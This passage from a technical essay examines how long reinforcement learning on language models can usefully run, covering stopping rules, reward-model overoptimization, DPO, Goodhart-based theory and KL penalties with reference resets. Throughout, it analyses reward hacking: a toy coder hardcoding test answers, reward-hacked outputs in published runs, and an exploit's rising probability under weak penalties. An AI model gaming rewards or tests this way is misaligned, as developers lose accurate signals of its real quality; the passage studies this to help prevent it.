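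Sevilla and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They claimed that developers who train for much too long will lose to those who don't, whether or not anybody does the calculation. The objections about chips also affect only the smaller part of the current estimate. If hardware stopped improving, threefold yearly progress in algorithms would still put the limit at about 11 months.

A more serious problem for the argument is that developers can sometimes adopt a new method during a run. The EleutherAI group cited RL from human feedback as an advance that could lengthen a run, because researchers would switch to it during training. A new architecture usually means starting again, but a better RL algorithm or a new set of tasks can be applied to existing weights. In those cases, a developer doesn't have to choose between continuing and starting later. The 11-month figure then limits how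 long one recipe lasts, but the weights can keep improving under the next.

### Why each reinforcement learning update costs more

Supervised training uses text that already exists, whereas in RL the model has to generate its own rollouts and keep generating new ones, because each update changes the policy. Ghosh, Bhargava and Dutta (2026), in *Compute-Efficient GRPO Training*, put the total cost of RL at 3 to 10 times that of supervised training for a model of the same size, though they did not measure it. They also say that when a second model assigns the rewards, running it can take 20 to 40 per cent of the computation.

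The extra arithmetic accounts for little of this. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as learning from it, so having the model write the tokens it learns from adds only a third to the arithmetic. Idle hardware adds more to the cost. A model writes one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching weights from memory, whereas in supervised training they process a whole passage at once. Denain and Wu assume that chips achieve 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in supervised training but only 5 to 20 per cent in RL (their appendix has 1 to 10 per cent). With the middle of these ranges and the extra arithmetic, an RL token is about three times as expensive as a supervised one, or nearly ten times with the appendix's figures. That fits the range Ghosh and colleagues give, but all of these inputs are assumptions.

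A developer also gets less information for the money from rollouts than from supervised examples. A supervised example of 10,000 tokens provides a correct answer at every token, while a rollout of the same length that is graded only pass or fail provides at most one bit.

Long agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps using software tools, add a delay that money can't easily remove. Suppose each attempt takes six hours, including time spent waiting for programs to run. If every update has to wait for its attempts to finish, 100 updates take 25 days. More chips allow more attempts at once, which makes each update more reliable, but they don't make a six-hour attempt much shorter. Developers can keep the hardware busy by updating the model while slower attempts are still running, but the model then learns from attempts that an older version produced. If the release date is fixed,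 developers can run out of time for more updates before they run out of budget.

These costs make it attractive to stop automatically. Ghosh and colleagues studied GRPO, a common RL method that samples several rollouts for each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their proposed rule ends the run when

$$\frac{\bar r_t - \bar r_{t-k}}{\bar r_t - \bar r_1} \le \delta$$

where $\bar r_t$ is the average reward at step $t$, $k$ is the length of a recent window and $\delta$ is a threshold that the developer chooses. If the reward began at 0.300, stood at 0.695 at the start of the window and is now 0.700, the window has contributed 1.25 per cent of the total gain. With a threshold of 2 per cent, training stops.

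In one study, researchers trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Each model's reward rose slowly, then steeply, and began to flatten about a fifth of the way through. About 70 to 80 per cent of the total improvement came before the plateau, but the plateau used most of the computation. The researchers recommend stopping after about 70 to 80 per cent of one pass through the data, because training beyond that point added almost nothing.

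That is sensible advice for saving money on small models, but the rule doesn't distinguish a finished model from one that has stopped discovering new behaviors. The toy model that almost never tried hardcoding would have met the condition at a reward of 0.8, even though it could still have reached 1.0. Ghosh and colleagues note that reward curves often level off well before the policy has converged.

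### Releases as snapshots

Faster release schedules have put more pressure on all of these decisions in 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) counted 14 flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the first 265 days of the year, one every 19 days. Anthropic's average interval fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second. According to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC in September that all the labs were speeding up, and attributed some of the recent rush to people returning from their summer holidays.

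Counting every release exaggerates how much the time for each model has shrunk. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, Opus 5 on July 24 and Opus 5.5 on September 22, at intervals of 57 and 60 days. The company was releasing more kinds of model over those months, but Opus releases were not speeding up. An interval of two months is still far below the 8.6 months that Epoch AI's formula allows.

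Customers switch models quickly enough to make delaying a release expensive. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports data from the cloud company Vercel showing that a model's usage has a half-life of six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. A developer who holds a model back for another month of training may lose much of the period in which it would have sold best.

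A developer can release one checkpoint and keep training from it, so the schedule may decide which version customers get without ending the optimization. Some release dates fit this pattern. Runeval's *Model Radar*, a timeline of model releases, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on September 22 and GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29. Pretraining a large model takes months, so the two probably shared a pretrained base or came from overlapping runs. Either way, OpenAI's work on the second model must have been well under way when the first came out. Anthropic's Mike Krieger said around the launch of Opus 5.5 that two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, would follow within weeks, and they arrived on September 28 and October 7. These dates show that developers plan releases as a series, but not whether one model's weights were the starting point for the next.

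Unplanned events also interrupt training. OpenAI paused RL on its frontier models in September 2026 after a security incident. It resumed on October 1 with stronger containment, which OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes.

A limit argument depends on how much training carries over from one release to the next. If each model starts from a fresh pretrained base, the effects of its predecessor's RL are mostly lost, except for what the new model learns from the predecessor's outputs. If developers keep training the same weights, a dozen short stages can add up to a long run, and the latest release date is a poor guide to how much optimization the model has undergone. However, the tasks and scoring rules are likely to change between stages, so the stages would not all push the model towards the same limit.

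## When does further training make a model worse, and can developers stop in time?

A developer who runs short of money or time stops while the model is still improving. But further training can also make a model worse. The proxy reward keeps rising while the quality the developers want peaks and then falls. Training past that peak is called *overoptimization*.

The toy coding model shows how this can happen if it has a third option, useless code that never passes the test. At the start of training, it writes useless code 50 per cent of the time, a general function 49 per cent of the time and hardcoded answers 1 per cent of the time. Under the natural policy gradient with exact gradients, the probability of each option after training time $t$ is proportional to $p\,e^{rt}$, where $p$ is its starting probability and $r$ is its average reward (0 for useless code, 0.8 for the general function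 and 1 for hardcoded answers).

| Training time | Useless code | General function | Hardcoded answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.40 |
| 5.3 | 1.4% | 93.1% | 5.5% | 0.80 |
| 19.5 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.90 |
| Limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |

Training makes the general function more common at first because it displaces useless code. Once the average reward passes 0.8, the general function scores below average, and training makes it rarer. The average reward rises the whole time, so developers can't tell from it when the general function starts to decline.

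### Measuring the peak

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of many runs, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model scored 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score of the language model's answers.

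They optimized in two ways. One was RL. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is the output. Best-of-n leaves the weights alone, but it still changes how likely each answer is. If an answer outscores a fraction $u$ of the model's answers, best-of-n multiplies its probability by $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected answers gives the KL divergence from the original model:

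$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is about 6 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 nats for $n = 60{,}000$, so 60 times as many samples add only about 4 nats.

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score over the original model fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

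Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, the gold score is highest at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. For RL, it is highest at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

where the gain equals $\beta d$. Take made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ for an RL run. The peak is at $d = e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, or 20 nats, and the gain there is 1.8 standard deviations of the gold score. At 148 nats the whole gain has gone. For best-of-n with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak comes at 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples.

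If a run ends at $c$ times the distance where the gain peaks, the formulas give a fraction $c(1 - \ln c)$ of the maximum gain for RL and $c(2 - c)$ for best-of-n, regardless of the coefficients.

| Distance $d$, as a multiple of the best | Share of maximum gain, RL | Share of maximum gain, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 89% | 75% |
| 2 | 61% | 0% |
| 2.7 | 0% | below 0% |

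Gao and colleagues found that in RL without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of updates, so $d$ is roughly proportional to the length of the run. A run that stops at half the best length therefore keeps most of the available gain, while one that continues to twice the best length loses well over a third of it, so a developer who is unsure where the peak lies should stop early.

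### What moves the peak

The peak is further out for larger proxies. For RL, $\alpha$ was about the same for proxies of every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The peak's location depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so a small change in that ratio can move the peak a long way. In the RL example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the maximum gain from 1.8 to 3.1 standard deviations.

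More comparisons also helped, once there were enough of them. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed one. In their simplified model the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain from optimizing against a proxy is at most

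$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $2M$ random draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly as $M$ grows. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithmic term, moving further from the original model cannot raise the ceiling and risks overoptimization.

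Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. Starting from 300,000 comparisons with $p = 1$, this tenfold increase raises the ceiling on the gain by 8 per cent. Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-of-logarithm pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the pattern explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. They used best-of-n and a method that reweights the original model's answers, so the 2.3-nat figure may not apply to RL. Gao and colleagues found that RL requires far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

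A developer can also collect new comparisons during training and retrain the proxy on the model's latest answers. Gao and colleagues estimated the effect of splitting the run into $k$ such rounds, on the assumption that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that distances add up:

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

This puts the peak $k$ times further away and makes it $k$ times higher. Four rounds in the RL example would give a gain of 7 standard deviations, which is hard to believe. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

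The size of the model under training made surprisingly little difference. Gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, which suggests that the more capable model did not find the proxy's flaws sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger model gained less, having started from a higher score. The comparison covered only two sizes, however, and Gao and colleagues thought that neither model could manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

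Gao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not improve the gold score, so the gap between the two widened. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings.

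### Which reward errors do harm

An inaccurate proxy does not always cause a decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If the proxy score rises by 1, the true score rises on average by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

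With equal variances, only half the apparent improvement is real, but the true score never falls. It falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the model changes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy trained on answers where the longer ones were always better. Its scores keep rising with length even after the answers have become too long.

How much an error matters also depends on what the model tends to write. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analysed this for policy gradient training on a single prompt, with exact gradients and a simplified policy. If the proxy's wrong score for an answer is below the model's starting average, the error is usually harmless because training makes the answer rarer anyway. An error on a very improbable answer also has little effect, because each answer influences the update in proportion to its probability.

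However, that second guarantee covers only a limited amount of training. The longer the run, the smaller the starting probability has to be, and the bound shrinks exponentially with training time. In the toy case, reducing the initial chance of hardcoding from one in a hundred to one in a billion only makes the peak come four times later. A flaw in the reward can be harmless in a short run and ruinous in a long one. (All of this assumes exact gradients, so there is no exploration gap.)

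Some errors in a proxy even help training. Policy gradient training can get stuck for a very long time on a mediocre answer that the model already gives often. A proxy that scores this answer too low keeps the model from getting stuck there.

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *ranking accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which it scores the better answer higher. This measure counts every mistake equally. Shang and colleagues designed versions of it that account for how much harm each mistake does, and these usually predicted the results of RL better. Their correlation with those results was still sometimes weak, so a good test score for a reward model is a poor guide to how long a developer can safely train against it.

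### Overoptimization without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It uses pairs of answers that people have ranked, and adjusts the language model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven settings of the limit on KL divergence. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries were better than those in the dataset.

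As the divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted the curve well. When the limit on divergence was loose, models did best after training on only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest declined less, and hardly at all with one of the three methods.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the model. Suppose one person prefers answer A to answer B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated answer C. The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of A and B change relative to each other. A model that gives A half the time and B the other half reaches the lowest possible loss, but so does a model that always answers C. The optimization limit in this case is a set of policies, including some that give only answers nobody has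 rated.

### A theory of when to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The possible policies then form a region with flat sides, and training tries to move through it in the direction that increases the proxy reward fastest. The true reward has its own direction, at an angle $\theta$ to the proxy's. If $\theta$ is less than 90 degrees, moving straight along the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. Sooner or later the path reaches the edge of the region and has to turn to follow the edge. Each turn takes the path further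 from the proxy's direction, and eventually the true reward may start to fall.

Let $\varphi$ be the angle between the path and the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the angle between the path and the true reward's direction is $\varphi + \theta$, and the true reward falls once this exceeds 90 degrees. That happens when $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. The developer can measure $\cos\varphi$ as the proxy reward gained per unit of distance, relative to what moving straight along the proxy's direction would yield. So the rule is to stop when

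$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R\rVert$$

where $\lVert R\rVert$ is the gain per unit of distance along the proxy's own direction. If the angle is at most 30 degrees, training should stop when progress falls below half its maximum rate. If it could be as large as 60 degrees, training should stop at 87 per cent.

To use the rule, a developer has to know an upper limit on $\theta$, which is how wrong the proxy might be. If the assumed limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ with expert judgements of the true reward, so the developer needs a trusted measure anyway. The rule also requires the frequency of every action in every state. A developer could estimate these frequencies from rollouts, but the estimates might be noisy and take a lot of compute, especially for a language model.

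In experiments on small artificial environments such as grids, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. The stopping rule prevented all of these declines, but it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle might fall. The rule is therefore worth using only where a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement.

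### Stopping in practice

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a simpler method with its reasoning model R1 and limited the number of updates. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that a precursor, R1-Zero, went through 10,400 RL steps on verifiable rewards. R1's last RL stage had 1,700 steps, and only the final 400 used rewards from models trained on preferences, because the team had found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. A chart of one such run in the article's supplement shows the helpfulness reward rising over about 700 steps while performance on Codeforces programming problems falls.

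Such a short stage leaves the model far from the policy that would score highest with the preference reward model. For rewards of this kind, the limit argument is about a model that developers have a practical reason not to build. But developers have to notice the decline and stop the run themselves, because the training method would not end it there. Guo and colleagues present the short stage as a stopgap and hope for more robust reward models. Verifiable rewards already allow much longer runs, although models can hack those too.

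The same decline occurs in newer and larger models. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family for 200 steps on either clinical counselling or creative writing. The reward models' scores kept rising, but the results on outside benchmarks did not. By the end of the counselling run, about 60 per cent of replies began with "Okay". Almost every story from the creative writing run contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt had asked for.

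They then tried to fix the reward during the run. Every five steps, a second language model read a sample of rollouts and looked for recurring faults that the reward model seemed to score highly. This second model could add a penalty for one fault at a time, and a judge model applied the penalties to all later rollouts.

| Training | Counselling benchmark: best, final | Writing benchmark: best, final |
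|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69, 3.37 | 58.9, 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92, 3.80 | 62.1, 60.5 |

The penalties raised the peak and made the later decline much smaller, but did not eliminate it. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model once on the habits they had discovered, and this did not prevent reward hacking. This is evidence against the idea that fresh data could repeatedly delay the peak, though it covers only a single round of retraining.

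### Why the peak is hard to see

The metrics a training program records automatically are little help in finding where a model's quality peaks. The proxy reward rises both before and after the peak. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between a checkpoint's training loss and its win rate, and the share of comparisons the model ranked correctly was equally uninformative among models of the same size.

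KL divergence can also mislead. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a small RL run on legal questions in which accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 per cent at step 15 to 44 per cent at step 30 and 33 per cent at step 45. The logged divergence was still below 0.01 nats. Programs often log an average per token, so this figure may not be comparable with those of Gao and colleagues, who measured divergence over whole answers. Even so, a developer who expected trouble only after several nats would have missed the decline.

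A developer also cannot simply reuse the stopping point from an earlier run. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), models trained against an AI judge hacked the reward sooner when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when it assessed one at a time. When the models had to write their solutions in short numbered steps, their performance peaked lower and eventually declined faster.

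Developers need a second measure that training does not optimize. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a computing service that ends an RL run after two consecutive drops in an evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. This rule caught 99 per cent of the runs that were overoptimizing and wrongly stopped 1.5 per cent of the healthy ones. Stopping when the training loss flattened caught only 38 per cent of the overoptimizing runs and wrongly stopped 25 per cent of the healthy ones. These figures depend on the curve shapes built into the simulation and on the assumption that the evaluation score tracks true quality apart from some random noise. Evaluating after every 5 per cent of a run saved 24 per cent of the planned computation, while evaluating after every 30 per cent saved less than 1 per cent.

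Noise makes a decline hard to detect near the peak, where the curve is flat. On the 84 legal questions, the first drop from 50 to 44 per cent is a difference of five questions, about what chance alone would produce. A developer could not be confident of the decline until the next checkpoint, by which point accuracy had fallen by a third. Larger test sets reduce the noise, but each judgement is expensive for counselling or creative writing.

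The second measure also must not share the proxy's flaws. R1's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares answers, rose from 75.6 to 92.3 during the last RL stage. But DeepSeek had used Arena-Hard's prompt format to produce the comparisons that trained its helpfulness reward model, so the benchmark was not a fully independent check. Codeforces was more independent because it tests whether a program solves a problem, but it measures programming rather than helpfulness.

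Human judgement can also fail to show that further training is making a model worse. Gao and colleagues point out that their gold model leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what people really want. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without holding it. If the people checking the result see it from the same angle as the people who gave the rewards, their ratings keep rising without a peak.

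## What does a penalty on distance from the original model do to the result?

Developers can change the objective so that even an endless run would settle below the maximum reward, rather than relying on stopping at the right time. They usually do this by adding a KL penalty on distance from the original model. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) was an early paper to use one on pretrained models that generate sequences, and the penalty later became a standard part of RL from human feedback.

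### The objective and its optimum

Training with a KL penalty maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for output $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $\beta$ is the price, in units of reward, of one nat of divergence. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

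Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\ln Z$. If we put this in place of the reward, the reference policy cancels and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity, in which a policy's value falls short of the best possible value by exactly $\beta$ times the policy's divergence from $\pi^*$.

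At the optimum, each output's probability is therefore its reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives an honest answer 99 per cent of the time and an exploit 1 per cent of the time, with rewards of 1 and 2. The odds of the exploit start at 1 to 99, and training to the optimum multiplies them by $e^{1/\beta}$.

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Final chance of the exploit | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) |
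|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 1.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7% | 1.07 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 1.60 | 2.09 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 2.00 | 4.56 |

Unlimited training on the penalized objective doesn't produce a pure reward maximizer, which would use the exploit every time. With $\beta = 1$, the resulting model is still honest 97 per cent of the time. But the protection disappears quickly as $\beta$ falls. The exploit becomes the more common answer once $\beta$ drops below its reward advantage divided by the logarithm of the starting odds against it, which is $1/\ln 99 \approx 0.22$ here. For an exploit that starts at one in a million, the threshold is 0.07. A developer who doesn't know that the exploit exists can't work out whether a run's $\beta$ is above or below the threshold.

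The penalty moves the optimum from infinitely far away in parameter space to a finite point. In this example, that point is $\theta = 1/\beta - 4.6$, where $\theta$ is the log odds of the exploit, and a run can reach it.

In the idealized training of the three-option coding model, each option's probability after time $t$ was proportional to $p\,e^{rt}$, which is the formula for $\pi^*$ with $t = 1/\beta$. Stopping at time $t$ without a penalty therefore gives the same policy as training forever with a penalty of $1/t$. Real algorithms don't follow that path exactly, but the equivalence fits what Gao and colleagues saw in their experiments with a penalty.

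### The optimum as a Bayesian update

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that we should read it that way. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the likelihood, and the optimum is the posterior. With $\beta = 0.5$, the extra point of reward multiplies the odds of the exploit by 7.4, which is too little to overcome prior odds of 99 to 1 against it.

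On this reading, the penalty keeps the model's probability spread over many outputs. Without it, maximizing reward puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues pointed out that this would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. They added that researchers had already seen text become repetitive and less fluent in translation, summarization and dialogue. Under the penalized objective, two outputs with equal rewards keep their original relative frequencies. Korbak and colleagues concluded that RL may be the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models.

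The algebra is undisputed, but the word "Bayesian" makes the result sound more reassuring than it is. In ordinary inference the likelihood comes from a model of how the evidence arose, whereas here the developers choose $\beta$, and the "posterior" turns into the reward maximizer as they lower it towards zero. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view gives little guidance on such settings. It also describes where training would end, not how it gets there, so it doesn't explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence in runs with human feedback.

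With this penalty, arguments about the optimization limit can't predict the result from the highest-scoring behaviour alone. The prediction also depends on how likely the starting model was to behave that way and how large $\beta$ was.

### When reward errors have a heavy tail

The derivation assumed that $Z$ is finite. But $Z$ is infinite, whatever the value of $\beta$, if the reward has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of a reward above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, then for any average proxy reward, however high, and any divergence from the original model, however small, some policy reaches that reward within that divergence. That policy's true quality may be no better than the original model's.

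The proof constructs such a policy. Pick a very high threshold $t$ and leave the model's behaviour alone, except that answers scoring above $t$ now appear with total probability $c/t$. Each of them adds at least about $t$, so the average reward rises by about $c$ or more. The cost in divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr(r > t)}$$

As $t$ grows, the model produces these answers less often, which lowers the penalty. The original model also produces them less often, which raises the penalty through the logarithm. If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the penalty falls to zero. The table compares a heavy tail with an exponential one for $c = 10$.

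| Threshold $t$ | Share of answers above it, after the change | Cost if $\Pr(r>t) = 1/t^3$ | Cost if $\Pr(r>t) = e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the last row, the model behaves as before in 99,999 of 100,000 answers, so its true quality barely changes. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

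Training probably would not find these policies. A run can reinforce only what it samples, and for $t = 1{,}000$ the original model would write a suitable answer once in a billion attempts. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, but the distributions mostly looked light-tailed. An adversarial search found an answer that scored 1.9 points above average, but the base model's probability of writing it was about $e^{-1340}$. Giving that answer 1 per cent of the time would increase the KL divergence from the base model by 13 nats and the average reward by only 0.02.

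A bounded reward, such as 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing, rules out the catastrophe but not ordinary reward hacking, since the exploit in the earlier example needed a reward of only 2. Light tails don't rule out reward hacking either. Gao and colleagues found overoptimization anyway, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in their reward models were not independent of quality. They conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why RL from human feedback has worked so well.

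### Why many reasoning runs dropped the penalty

In 2025, several developers of reasoning models removed the KL term. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source RL system, argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) makes the same observation and adds that the penalty isn't worth the computation needed to keep a copy of the reference model running. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) notes only that its method has no KL term, like other recent work. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) then uses a baseline without a penalty, citing Magistral and MiniMax as precedent.

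When models diverge despite a penalty, it shows only that the penalty was too weak to prevent it. Other teams found that the penalty limited training. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Open-Reasoner-Zero project found that it slowed the growth of response length. The Skywork-OR1 team found that it kept the model so close to the reference that scores on competition mathematics levelled off. One purpose of the penalty is to keep the model within the range where a learned reward model is accurate, and this matters less when a program checks the answer.

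Removing the penalty sometimes made results worse. In *APO* (2025), where the models process images as well as text, the unpenalized model learned reasoning tasks faster at first, but its performance later declined, and it did worse on general benchmarks throughout. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training without the penalty easily collapsed, and a penalty coefficient of just 0.0001 prevented this.

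NVIDIA used the same coefficient in *Scaling Up RL* (2025) and suggested that the results differ because the penalty is unnecessary for a raw pretrained model but useful for one that has already learned to reason. That can't be the whole explanation, because Skywork and NVIDIA both started from a model that had already learned to reason from R1's outputs. Skywork used the 7-billion-parameter version, and NVIDIA used the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

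A penalty coefficient of 0.0001 hardly changes the optimization limit. If a correct answer earns one point more than an incorrect one, the optimum multiplies the correct answer's relative odds by $e^{10{,}000}$, making it the more likely of the two even if the starting model was $10^{4{,}000}$ times less likely to write it. Any stabilizing effect of such a small penalty therefore occurs during training, before the model reaches the limit.

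### Moving the reference

Even so, NVIDIA found that the KL term could come to dominate the loss as training went on, until the updates achieved little. The estimator NVIDIA used for the divergence may have contributed. For each sample, it computes $\rho - \ln\rho - 1$, where $\rho$ is the output's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one. This ratio is enormous when the current model writes something the reference would have written far more often. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding agent from the company Cursor, keeps a KL term but estimates it with $-\ln\rho$, because the variance of the estimator NVIDIA used grows drastically as the two policies move apart.

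NVIDIA's remedy, a method called ProRL, was to periodically replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the model, usually after validation scores had fallen or stopped improving. Training went through eight consecutive runs, and one reset restored coding performance after a sharp drop. The team also reinitialized the optimizer at each reset and sometimes changed the data, the reward or the number of rollouts, so we can't attribute all of the later gains to the resets.

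Resetting the reference to the current model after each round lets training move the model further from the original. Each round multiplies the exploit's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$ again, so if every round reaches its optimum, $i$ rounds give the same result as a single run with a penalty of $\beta/i$. In the honest-or-exploit example with $\beta = 1$, the exploit's probability is 2.7 per cent after one round, 7 per cent after two, 60 per cent after five and 99.6 per cent after ten. A model can stay close to its reference in every round and still end up maximizing reward almost perfectly. The value of $\beta$ in a training report therefore doesn't show how far the final model is from the original unless the reader also knows how often the reference was reset.

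Resets can still work better than weakening the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares them with a schedule that lowers the coefficient to $\beta/i$ in round $i$ and keeps the original reference. The two have the same theoretical optimum, but resets gave better results. The paper's explanation is that a recent reference keeps the model near a region where the reward model has proved accurate.

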